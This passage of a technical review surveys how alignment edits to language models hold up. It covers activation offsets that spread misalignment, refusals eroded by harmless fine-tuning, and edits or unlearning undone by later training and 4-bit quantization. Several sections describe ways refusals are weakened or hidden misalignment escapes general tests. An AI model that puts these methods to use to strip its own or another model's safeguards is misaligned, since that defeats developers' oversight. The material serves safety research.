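An activation offset can also spread harmful behavior from a narrow task to other topics. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, then ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding requests and averaged the difference in activations at selected layers. They added three times this average to the original model's activations throughout the prompt and for the first few tokens of the answer.

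The table shows how often each model gave a coherent, harmful answer to requests from StrongREJECT, a collection of 313 harmful prompts.

| Model | Original (%) | Fine-tuned on insecure code (%) | Original with offset (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 |
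| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 |

Offsets computed from models trained on secure code did not cause comparable increases in harmful answers, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the harm. The offset also did more than reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, since it caused harmful answers in Gemma and Llama even though fine-tuning had reduced them in those models.

In a separate series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B, the offset's strength made a large difference. At its natural size, the offset produced harmful answers to 0.32% of requests. The rate rose to 37.4% at 2.5 times that size, then fell to 12.8% at 3 times and zero at 5 times. At the highest strength, however, only four of the model's 313 answers were coherent enough to count, which matches the fall in utility that Xu and colleagues measured. An inspector who records only the rate of harmful answers could therefore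 mistake a broken model for a safe one.

These tests measure something different from the original experiments on emergent misalignment. StrongREJECT contains openly harmful requests, so a high score mainly shows that the model has stopped refusing them. Rao and colleagues ran the same benchmark on their emergently misaligned models and found no strong effect, because those models misbehaved mainly on harmless questions. Cao and colleagues' results show that an offset from a narrow task can weaken refusals broadly, but they are weaker evidence that the offset reproduces the rest of emergent misalignment.

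### How robust the evidence is

Rao and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is more fragile than earlier work suggested. They trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model. Further risky examples did not misalign it again. After the team made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

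They also looked for a warning sign that Turner and colleagues had reported, a sudden rotation in the adapter's direction when misalignment begins. They saw a spike around step 200 of training, but it did not coincide with the change in behavior, so an inspector should not rely on such a rotation to detect the problem. They did reproduce the basic finding that narrow training with a single rank-1 adapter makes the model misbehave on unrelated questions.

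The size of the effect is harder to establish. Domingues and colleagues point out that published misalignment rates depend on a few test questions, on the model that judges the answers and on the cutoffs for calling an answer misaligned. Their benchmark, EMERGE, uses 3,202 test items to measure eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It compares most of the fine-tuned models with controls trained on the same prompts but with good answers. Across eight models and 13 training sets, some models had nearly the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehaved in very different ways, so a single score would be a poor basis for approving an alignment edit.

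### Attempts to narrow an edit

One approach is inoculation prompting, which changes the training examples by adding an instruction that asks for the bad behavior, so the model can fit the examples without changing how it responds to ordinary prompts. Drake and Eberstadt found that it reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero after training on insecure code. Such a result needs careful testing, because *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment in which inoculation prompting hid misalignment from general tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the training data.

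Xu and colleagues changed the training objective instead. Their method, SPLIT, protects utility by training the edit to keep both contrasting answers likely. It also adds a penalty when the preference log-odds are below a chosen margin. Replacing ordinary supervised training with SPLIT raised the combined AxBench score for offsets from 1.45 to 1.65 in Gemma and from 1.58 to 1.65 in Qwen.

A third approach limits where an offset acts. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, added a vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. This changes the keys and values that the model stores for those tokens, which affect later tokens through attention. The model then generates its answer without further intervention.

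The team trained the vector's direction and strength together, so they didn't need to search for a good strength afterwards. They compared the result with vectors trained the same way but added at every token. The table gives AxBench scores from 0 to 2, accuracy on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, and how well steering worked on the GSM8K prompts, which were about 1,000 tokens long.

| Model | Where the vector acts | AxBench | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Steering on GSM8K prompts (0–2) |
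|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Nowhere | – | 54.0 | 79.0 | – |
| | Every token | 0.77 | 37.8 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.80 | 51.3 | 50.3 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Nowhere | – | 74.0 | 93.0 | – |
| | Every token | 0.89 | 41.3 | 4.2 | 0.75 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.91 | 56.2 | 66.8 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Nowhere | – | 74.0 | 97.0 | – |
| | Every token | 0.98 | 39.2 | 6.9 | 0.90 |
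| | Four prompt tokens | 1.10 | 59.2 | 79.2 | 1.08 |

Limiting the vector to four tokens slightly improved the AxBench scores and preserved far more of the models' mathematical ability. Some loss is probably unavoidable because the steered model has to bring up an unrelated concept while solving a problem. Asking for the concept in the prompt also reduced Qwen's GSM8K accuracy, from 97.0% to 93.4%.

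On the long GSM8K prompts, the four-token vectors steered the two Gemma models less effectively than vectors applied at every token. Full-strength vectors applied at every token were also the most resistant to prompts that told the model to avoid the concept, which matters if an alignment edit has to withstand a hostile user.

A vector applied to only a few tokens can still affect many topics, because it is used on every prompt. Cao and colleagues stopped applying their offsets after the first few tokens of the answer, but the offsets still weakened refusals in all 16 categories of harmful request they tested on Qwen3.5-27B.

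## What later fine-tuning does to an earlier change

Developers and their customers often train a model further after someone has edited it, for example to teach it a company's products or writing style. Glass and colleagues measured how much of embedded steering's effect remains after this kind of training and found large differences between models.

### Embedded steering after further training

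The team made two separate edits to each of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit strengthened a direction linked to brief answers, and the other suppressed refusals. They then trained every parameter of the edited models with either supervised or reinforcement learning. The supervised training used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca. The reinforcement learning ran for about 420 steps on prompts from Anthropic's hh-rlhf collection, and a separate model scored the answers.

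To measure brevity, they asked each model for very brief answers to 300 broad questions and recorded the average length L in tokens. The preservation score is the share of the edit's effect that remains:

P = (L_base − L_ft) / (L_base − L_steer)

Here "base" is the original model, "steer" is the edited model and "ft" is the edited model after further training. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's answers averaged 169.8 tokens originally, 85.1 after the edit and 70.2 after supervised training, so P is 1.18, or 118%. P is zero when answers after further training are as long as they were before the edit. For refusals, P uses the refusal rate instead of answer length.

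| Model | Brevity, supervised (%) | Brevity, reinforcement (%) | Refusals, supervised (%) | Refusals, reinforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100 | 95 | 38 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 118 | 109 | 47 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B | 122 | 102 | 56 | 101 |
| Qwen3-14B | 29 | 113 | 15 | 98 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | −3 | 96 | −4 | 89 |
| Average | 73 | 103 | 31 | 98 |

Three models kept the whole brevity effect and two lost most or all of it, so the 73% average describes none of them well. Qwen3's low score is partly an artifact of its answers already being short before the edit. The edit removed only 14 tokens, so regaining 10 brought the score down to 29%.

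The preservation score can also mislead because further training can change unedited models too. Glass and colleagues checked this by training unedited models. Reinforcement training shortened those models' answers from an average of 107.8 tokens to 95.9, while the edited models' answers stayed at about 60. The gap therefore shrank from 47 tokens to 37, but the score of 103% does not reflect this. For SOLAR, the score errs in the opposite direction. After supervised training, the edited model refused 62% of harmful requests, slightly more than the original model's 60%, so its score is negative. But the same training raised the unedited model's refusal rate to 79%, so the edit still lowered refusals by 17 points.

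The results don't show that reinforcement learning disturbs edits less than supervised training, because the two used different data and the supervised training had a learning rate ten times higher. The supervised data, OpenOrca, also contains refusals for the model to imitate. The reinforcement training used only prompts, and the edited models rarely produced a refusal for it to reward. Glass and colleagues warn against comparing the two methods.

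They attribute the greater loss of the refusal edit to the training data, since OpenOrca contains some refusals but little that would train a model to give long-winded answers. This is plausible, but they did not vary the share of opposing examples, so it is unknown what share is enough to undo an edit.

### How behavior returns while the edit stays in place

Two measurements show how little of the edit disappeared. The vector recovery ratio compares how strongly a matrix W writes along the edited direction d at each stage:

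ρ = (‖dᵀW_ft‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖) / (‖dᵀW_orig‖ − ‖dᵀW_steer‖)

The row dᵀW determines how much the matrix writes along d for each input, and ‖dᵀW‖ is the length of that row. A ratio of 1 would mean training had restored the original strength. The ratio averaged 0.004 over 20 runs, and the highest value was 0.019.

The reversal fraction is stricter, because it counts only changes that cancel the edit:

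rev = −⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²

E is the change the edit made to the matrix, U is the change later training made, and ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This fraction averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

Suppose an edit removes d = (0, 1) from a matrix, changing its bottom row from (3, 4) to zero. Later training changes the row to (0.4, −0.3). Its length was originally 5 and is now 0.5, so ρ is 0.1. The matrix writes along d again, but the new row is perpendicular to the original, so it responds to different inputs and the reversal fraction is zero.

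Something similar happened in the real models. Training changed what the matrices wrote along d about 2.9 times as much as along a random direction, but the change was nearly perpendicular to the original pattern, with an average cosine of 0.071. These changes were small, so the behavior may have returned mainly through another mechanism. Training can also change the matrices that read the residual stream, teaching them to trigger a refusal from some other sign that a request is harmful. The team did not measure changes to those matrices.

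Glass and colleagues did not determine how the old behavior returned. They suspect that the original direction no longer controls the restored behavior, in which case repeating the edit would not help, but they did not test this either. Across the 20 runs, how much of the edit's direction the weights had regained did not correlate significantly with how much of the old behavior had returned.

All these runs used full fine-tuning, but the team expects the edit to stay in place under LoRA too, since a low-rank update can change the weights in fewer ways. Keeping the edit in place would not protect the behavior, however.

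### Editing facts with a formula

Research on fact editing offers a larger set of tests. For example, a developer might want a model to name a different company as the maker of a product. Closed-form methods calculate the weight change from a formula, without training the weights.

MEMIT, developed by Meng and colleagues, treats an MLP's down matrix W as a lookup table. The matrix receives a vector called a key, which identifies the subject, and returns a vector with information about it. For each new fact, MEMIT first finds an output vector that would make the model give the new answer. It then calculates the change Δ that comes closest to producing these outputs while leaving other outputs alone:

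Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys for the new facts, and the columns of V₁ are the desired outputs. K₀ holds keys from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay the same. The difference V₁ − WK₁ is the error to correct, and the inverse matrix reduces the correction along input directions that ordinary text uses heavily. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

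With so many keys to protect, MEMIT usually has to accept small changes to their outputs. AlphaEdit, a later method by Fang and colleagues, requires ΔK₀ = 0 instead. It restricts the change to the null space of the protected keys, meaning the input directions they do not use. To find these directions, it writes K₀K₀ᵀ as QΛQᵀ, where the columns of Q are perpendicular directions and Λ measures how much the keys use each one. The columns with values near zero form a smaller matrix Q̂, and the projector is

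P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

AlphaEdit then considers only changes of the form ΔP. Because PK₀ is approximately zero, these changes have almost no effect on the protected outputs.

For example, suppose the protected key is (1, 1) and the new fact's key is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) to one row of W raises that row's output by 1 for the new key and leaves it unchanged for the protected key.

### How many edited facts survive

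In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. In the main comparison, they inserted facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset, and then trained the models on commonsense questions. The success rate of the edits fell by an average of 38.1% under full fine-tuning and 28.7% under LoRA. The LoRA figure should probably be about 30%, because the paper's success rates suggest that the columns for LoRA and its variant DoRA are swapped.

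The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the percentage of successful edits when the team inserted 100 facts.

| Model | Editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
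| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| | AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA only in Llama 2, where it reduced the success rate by 74% on average over all numbers of edits. It did less damage than LoRA in GPT-J (5%) and GPT2-XL (35%). Within GPT2-XL, the editing method affected which kind of fine-tuning did more damage. A developer therefore cannot assume that earlier edits will remain intact when customers use LoRA.

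Larger sets of edits were generally more fragile. In GPT-J, fine-tuning with LoRA reduced the success rate of MEMIT edits by 10% for a set of 100 edits and by 31% for a set of 10,000. The losses also depended on the scoring. They were generally smaller on CounterFact, another collection of facts, where the new answer only has to be more likely than the old one for an edit to count as successful.

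AlphaEdit's edits usually faded more than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the null space, the directions that ordinary inputs don't use, because the training loss doesn't penalize changes there. This explanation seems incomplete, because in plain gradient descent each example changes the weight matrix W by an error signal multiplied by the input, so training on inputs that don't use a direction doesn't change how W responds to it. Fine-tuning may instead alter earlier layers, so that the subject produces a different key and no longer retrieves the stored answer.

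Fine-tuning that erased an edit did not always restore the original answer. In one example, an edit changed an engraver's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found the same pattern when they edited GPT-2 XL to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The edited model gave Apple a probability of 99.2%. After 1.2 passes through unrelated web text, that probability had fallen to 4.9% and the most likely answer was Intel. Microsoft, the correct answer, did not return to the top three.

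Wen and Zhang also compared edited facts with facts the model had learned in its original training. They filtered the fine-tuning data to remove text that mentioned either set. Editing reduced recall of the original facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed through four kinds of fine-tuning. Edited facts generally fared worse, although those edited with a method called MALMEN did nearly as well as the original facts in three of the four.

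The edited answers started with probabilities above 99%, compared with about 60% for original facts, so a model's confidence in an edit is a poor guide to how long the edit will last. Wen and Zhang suggest that original knowledge lasts longer because the model learned it from many different phrasings and stores it across more layers.

### Whether freezing the edited layers helps

Cheng and colleagues found that edits succeeded less often when they froze the edited layers during later fine-tuning than when they trained every layer. After 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2, 96% succeeded on CounterFact. The figure was 98% after the team fine-tuned every layer, 72% after they trained only the unedited layers and 66% after they trained only the edited ones. They suggest that training fewer layers forces larger changes in each, which disrupts facts stored across several layers.

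The comparison may mistakenly use GPT2-XL's results for Llama 2 with all layers trained. Its success rates of 98%, and 90.55% with 1,000 edits, exactly match the paper's main results for GPT2-XL. The main results for Llama 2, with the same editing method and test, are much lower, at 48% to 66% and 49% to 57% respectively. If the higher figures do belong to GPT2-XL, training only the unedited layers of Llama 2 preserved more edits than training all of its layers.

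Wen and Zhang's results would fit that reading. They edited one early layer of GPT-2 XL and varied which of its 48 layers they trained afterwards. The edited facts lasted as well as the original ones when they trained only the layers after the fortieth. When they trained a five-layer window, the edits degraded most if the window was centered on the edited layer.

Even on the favorable reading, freezing the edited layers did not fully protect the edits in Llama 2. Training the other layers still reduced the edits' success rate from 96% to 72%. Freezing also makes the new task harder to learn, and it becomes impractical once edits occupy most of the layers.

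### Safety training held in ordinary weights

Developers usually align a model by training it to refuse harmful requests, which spreads the change through its weight matrices instead of storing it as a separate edit. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four earlier studies for the finding that fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken this alignment. A filter for harmful data would not catch these examples, because they are harmless.

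Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, studied why refusals can collapse while general ability falls only slightly. They used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights, and found that the sensitivity for safety was concentrated in a few directions. They argue that refusing depends on a narrow route from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it, and that fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can disrupt this route in the MLP matrices near the output.

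A few safety examples restored refusals, which suggests that the model could still recognize harmful requests. This could also explain why refusals returned in the experiments of Glass and colleagues, where a small share of refusals in the data seems to have been enough to restore them.

Harmless fine-tuning can also increase refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate rose from 82% to 95% after LoRA training on harmless data.

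LoRA often damages safety less than full fine-tuning does. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced the early collapse in safety, but that this protection weakened with more training. Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) found in *SPQR* that LoRA also preserved safety better in image generators for most of the more robust safety methods, but that the weaker methods failed under both kinds of fine-tuning.

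None of this work establishes how an ordinary adapter's rank affects the damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, trained adapters of rank 16 and 64 but averaged their results. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, varied the rank of a special adapter that takes over part of the original weights. Harmful answers stayed rare at ranks from 128 to 512 and increased sharply at 1,024. But in this method, a higher rank also lets training change more of the original weights, including some that matter for safety, so the result may not apply to ordinary LoRA.

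### Why safety scores need a capability baseline

Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that studies of this erosion often choose their training settings arbitrarily. Developers normally keep the fine-tuned version that does its task best, so researchers should measure task performance and compare the safety of the best-performing versions.

The measured effect of fine-tuning on safety can depend on when training stops. The team trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, then gave them 1,840 harmful prompts. Safety usually declined during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. By the fifth pass, which usually gave the best accuracy, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before. Measuring safety after only one pass would therefore have overstated the damage a typical developer would cause.

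A broken model can also look dangerous. After training on ARC, a dataset of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model often replied to harmful prompts with a single letter too. Llama Guard, the model that judged safety, classified many of these replies as unsafe. The measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27% before training to 49% for the version with the best accuracy. A single letter can't provide harmful instructions, so much of this increase reflects lost ability. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring the coherence of answers as well.

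The measured effect of fine-tuning also depends on the test prompts. After training on grade-school mathematics, the larger Llama model seemed safer than the original on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. To check whether an alignment edit still works after fine-tuning, a developer therefore needs to use the same prompts and the same judge before and after.

### Whether restricting updates preserves safety

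Several methods try to prevent the damage by limiting how fine-tuning can change the weights. SafeLoRA takes the difference between the weights of a model's safety-trained and base versions. After ordinary LoRA training, it projects the update onto the directions of this difference wherever the update is too dissimilar to it.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA, choosing the most accurate version of each. When the larger Llama model was trained on mathematics, SafeLoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 3.2% and lowered accuracy by less than a point. On a science dataset, however, harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 6.7% and accuracy fell by 4 points. SafeLoRA can evidently help, but a developer would have to check each case.

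GuardSpace, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses the same kind of projector as AlphaEdit for a different purpose. AlphaEdit protects ordinary knowledge from an edit, while GuardSpace protects refusals from ordinary training. The team ran several hundred harmful prompts through the model and recorded the inputs X to each linear layer. They then built a projector P onto the directions that these inputs do not use, and trained an adapter of the form

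(W′ + BAP)x

where W′ is the frozen part of the weights. Since PX = 0, the adapter adds nothing for the recorded inputs, whatever values A and B take during training.

The exact guarantee covers only the recorded inputs. If the prompts contain more tokens than the layer has input dimensions, they may use every direction at least slightly. The software then has to treat small values as zero, which makes the protection approximate. The protection extends to new harmful prompts only insofar as they resemble the recorded ones. With 120 recorded prompts, 24.8% of answers to unseen harmful requests were still harmful. With more than about 220, the share fell to 4–6%.

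In most of their tests, Zhang and colleagues deliberately included harmful examples, which made up 10% of the training data. They also trained Llama 2 7B Chat on harmless mathematics problems alone, which is closer to routine fine-tuning. The table includes AsFT, which discourages weight changes that depart from the weight difference SafeLoRA uses.

| Method | Harmful answers after harmless training (%) | Mathematics accuracy after harmless training (%) | Harmful answers after training with 10% harmful data (%) |
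|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.4 | 13.8 | 2.4 |
| LoRA | 8.8 | 24.6 | 56.0 |
| SafeLoRA | 8.8 | 24.6 | 36.0 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 26.0 | 3.6 |

(The original model had no training, so its figures are the same throughout.)

After routine fine-tuning, GuardSpace and AsFT both kept harmful answers close to the original level, while ordinary LoRA more than tripled them, so the table gives no safety reason to prefer GuardSpace to AsFT for this use. GuardSpace has a large advantage only when the training data is contaminated. SafeLoRA's results after harmless training are identical to LoRA's, perhaps because the update never met the condition for projection.

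AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) present in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, penalizes risky changes instead of forbidding them. It splits an adapter's update into an alignment-critical part, ΔW_A, and the rest. The main penalty is

λ‖F^(1/2) ΔW_A‖²

where F is the Fisher information matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If F has the values 9 and 1 for two directions, a change of a given size costs nine times as much in the first as in the second. Two further penalties stabilize the rest of the update and keep the two parts from overlapping.

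Das and colleagues report 50% less alignment drift in the best case than with standard LoRA or full fine-tuning. They also report no loss on the new tasks. Part of the evidence comes from DriftCheck, a set of 10,000 short prompts that they compiled themselves. The method calculates F from the loss on the new task, so a direction with a high value may not matter for safety. However, the team found that updates along the most sensitive directions reduced correct refusals.

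These methods reduce erosion, but a developer who releases a model's weights can't make anyone use them. They protect existing refusal training, and none of these experiments tests whether they would also protect a separate alignment edit. Cheng and colleagues propose a similar projection to protect edited facts from later training, but have not tried it.

### Reapplying a frozen offset or bias term

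An activation offset could avoid part of the problem, because fine-tuning the model's weights does not change a vector kept in a separate file. A developer could remove the offset, train the model and then add it back. A developer could also preserve a bias term by freezing it during training or restoring its recorded value afterward.

The stored numbers would survive exactly, but their effect might not. If a later matrix W reads an offset v from the residual stream, the offset contributes Wv to the result, ignoring the rescaling before the matrix. After fine-tuning has changed the matrix by ΔW, the contribution is

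(W + ΔW)v = Wv + ΔWv

The second term is new, and each later layer can add further differences. If the offset is active during training, examples that oppose it can teach the model to compensate, as seems to have happened with embedded steering. If the developer removes the offset first, training creates no pressure to counteract it, though the layers that read it may still change.

None of the studies above tests what later fine-tuning does to an alignment edit. Glass and colleagues recommend run-time steering where the software allows it, because a developer can recompute the vector after fine-tuning. But a recomputed vector is a new edit, so an inspector would have to check its side effects again.

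The closest evidence comes from mathematics. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) computes vectors on one small reasoning model and adds them unchanged to two others with the same architecture. Using one trained vector per layer, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) measured how much of the benefit carries over between versions of the same model. In three model families, vectors trained on the instruction-tuned version gave the base model 28% to 38% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. Vectors from versions specialized in mathematics gave 32% and 74% in the two families that had one.

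These transfers run from a fine-tuned model back to its base, whereas a developer would need the reverse. They also involve much more training than a typical customer's fine-tuning, so an offset might keep more of its effect after a small update. But an alignment offset that kept only a third of its effect could easily fail its original tests, even though its file was unchanged.

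## What quantization does to a small weight change

Developers often quantize a model before running or releasing it, because 4-bit weights use about a quarter of the memory of 16-bit ones. The rounding can undo an earlier edit. The arithmetic and several experiments suggest that the usual explanation, that rounding erases small weight changes, is only partly right.

### Rounding to a grid

A simple quantizer replaces each weight w with the nearest multiple of a step s:

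Q(w) = s × round(w/s), where s = max|w| / 2ᴺ⁻¹

N is the number of bits, and max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group that shares the grid. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, the step is 1/8 (0.125) at 4 bits and 1/128 (about 0.0078) at 8 bits.

Suppose an edit adds 0.003 to each weight, and 4-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.125. A weight of 0.050 becomes 0.053, and both values round to zero. A weight of 0.061 becomes 0.064, which is past the midpoint of 0.0625, so it rounds to 0.125 instead of zero. For a weight at a random position between two rounded values, the chance of crossing a midpoint is the size of the change divided by the gap between those values. This chance is 2.4% at 4 bits and 38% at 8 bits.

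### Forgotten text that returned at 4 bits

The best-known examples come from unlearning, which is further training to make a model forget particular texts. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested two unlearning methods on two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on the Harry Potter books and the other on BBC news articles. Gradient ascent (GA) makes the model less likely to produce the texts, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats them as answers to avoid. The team combined each method with one of two safeguards for the model's other knowledge, either ordinary training on texts to keep (GDR) or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on those texts (KLR).

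The table shows how closely the models' continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Lower scores mean better forgetting.

| Model | Books, unrounded | Books, 8 bits | Books, 4 bits | News, unrounded | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 |
| GA + GDR | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| GA + KLR | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 |
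| NPO + GDR | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 |
| NPO + KLR | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 |

On average, these models retained 21% of the knowledge they should have forgotten, and rounding their weights to 4 bits raised that to 83%. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference. GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to reduce the rounding error, gave about the same results as simple rounding.

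Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning changes the weights so little that quantization rounds the original and unlearned weights to almost the same values. Their remedy, SURE, uses a higher learning rate on the parts of the model most involved in the text to be unlearned. For GA + KLR on the books, SURE kept the score after 4-bit quantization at 16.4. But one of the four models trained with SURE scored zero on a test of general knowledge.

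Later methods avoid much of the recovery. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding raised its score for copying the news articles from 1.1 to 5.8, but not its score for copying the books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at either 4 or 8 bits.

### Whether rounding erases a small change

When a weight crosses a midpoint, it moves by a whole quantization step, which the standard explanation leaves out. In the 4-bit example, the step is 0.125 and 2.4% of the weights cross, so the average movement across all weights is 0.024 × 0.125 = 0.003, exactly the size of the original change.

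What grows is the noise. For a change δ smaller than the step, the movement of a single weight has a standard deviation of

√(|δ|(s − |δ|))

This is 0.019 at 4 bits, about six times the change itself, and 0.0038 at 8 bits, about 1.3 times the change.

The edit's effect depends on whether the weight changes add up. For example, suppose an output is the sum of 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, multiplied by their weights. If every change of 0.003 has the same sign as its input, the edit shifts the output by 12.3. After rounding to 4 bits, the average shift is still 12.3, with noise of about 1.2. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the inputs, the edit typically shifts the output by only 0.19, which is much smaller than the noise. About 98 weights cross a rounding boundary in either case, so you can't tell from the number of crossings whether the effect survives.

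Rounding preserves the average change only if the original weights are spread randomly across the grid. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounding to whole numbers erases the change by returning it to 5. But that weight starts exactly on a grid point. If it had started at 5.3, the same change would have produced 5.6, which rounds to 6.

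Their experiment shows both cases. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 on conversations in a distinctive style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. They then rounded the weights to FP8, an 8-bit format whose steps are larger for larger weights. The score fell to 1.081 with a separate grid for each block of weights, preserving 58% of the gain, and to 1.323 with one for each channel, preserving 74%. The cosine between the weight changes before and after rounding was only 0.24 to 0.26. Keeping the whole change and adding unrelated noise four times as large would give about the same cosine, since 1/√17 is 0.24.

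The team then chose the grids to minimize the total rounding error. In one version, the error fell by 41%, but the style score dropped to 0.260, close to its starting value. DeepSeek had released the original weights in FP8, and Yu and colleagues had converted them to 16 bits before training. The search may therefore have found grids close to DeepSeek's own, where the original weights lay on grid points and small changes rounded back to them. When the team instead chose grids that preserved the sign of each change, the score recovered to as much as 1.761.

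The standard explanation therefore applies best to models first released in low precision. A developer who edits such a model and converts it back to the same format could lose most of a small edit.

### Counting the weights that cross

Several newer studies still use crossings to measure whether an edit survives. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) applied GA + GDR to Llama 2 7B on the news articles. The average weight changed by about 0.00003, and 83% of the weights did not change at all. After rounding, the original and unlearned models shared 99.19% of their values at 8 bits and 100.00% (to two decimal places) at 4 bits.

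The 8-bit figure is hard to reconcile with the standard explanation. Zhang and colleagues used the same method on the same kind of model and articles, and the forgetting persisted after 8-bit quantization. If both results hold, a model can keep an edit even though rounding removes the change in more than 99% of its weights.

The 4-bit figure also comes from an unrealistic grid. Mishra and Mehreen calculated it with one grid for the whole model and a step of 0.268, although most weights in such a model are a few hundredths in size. Practical tools give each row or small block of weights its own grid. With a step of 0.01, a change of 0.00003 would move about 0.3% of the weights to the next grid point, or about 20 million in a model with 7 billion. If the weights were randomly placed between grid points, those steps would add up to nearly the same total movement in the direction of the original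 change.

QUAIL tries to increase the number of crossings by adding a penalty during unlearning:

(1/K) Σ max(0, ½ − |z′ₖ − zₖ|)

Here zₖ and z′ₖ are the original and unlearned models' scores for token k, and K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The penalty is zero once every score has changed by at least one half. Small weight changes can be enough for this, since 4,096 changes of 0.003 can together shift an output by 12.3. The penalty therefore doesn't necessarily force larger weight changes, although Mishra and Mehreen argue that it does.

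Their results show no clear benefit from the penalty. Without it, 4-bit rounding raised the copying score from 0 to 24.4. With the penalty, the ten settings they tried had 4-bit scores between 24.2 and 37.0, compared with 36.2 for the original model.

*Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) concentrates the change in a few layers. Its method, FOM-UL, compares how much each layer matters for the texts to forget and for the texts to keep. It trains the layers where the ratio of the first to the second is highest, and adds more only if the model still remembers too much. To show that the changes survive rounding, the paper reports a bin-change fraction, where a bin is the range of values that round to the same grid point.

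They define this fraction in two inconsistent ways. One definition counts weights that change by at least half a step, and the other counts weights whose rounded value changes. With a step of 0.125, moving a weight from −0.05 to 0.02 counts only under the first definition, because the change exceeds half a step but both values round to zero. Moving it from 0.061 to 0.064 counts only under the second.

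The reported numbers are also inconsistent. For FOM-UL, the median change was 1.18 times half a step, so at least half of the weights should count under the first definition, but the reported fraction is 5.6%.

Even if the fraction is accurate, it does not predict which methods lose the most. The table gives memorization scores for Llama-3.2-1B on a scale of 0 to 10. The original model scored 5.80 before rounding. LUNAR, one of the comparison methods, redirects the model's internal activations.

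| Method | Bin-change fraction (%) | Unrounded | 8 bits | 4 bits | Rise at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
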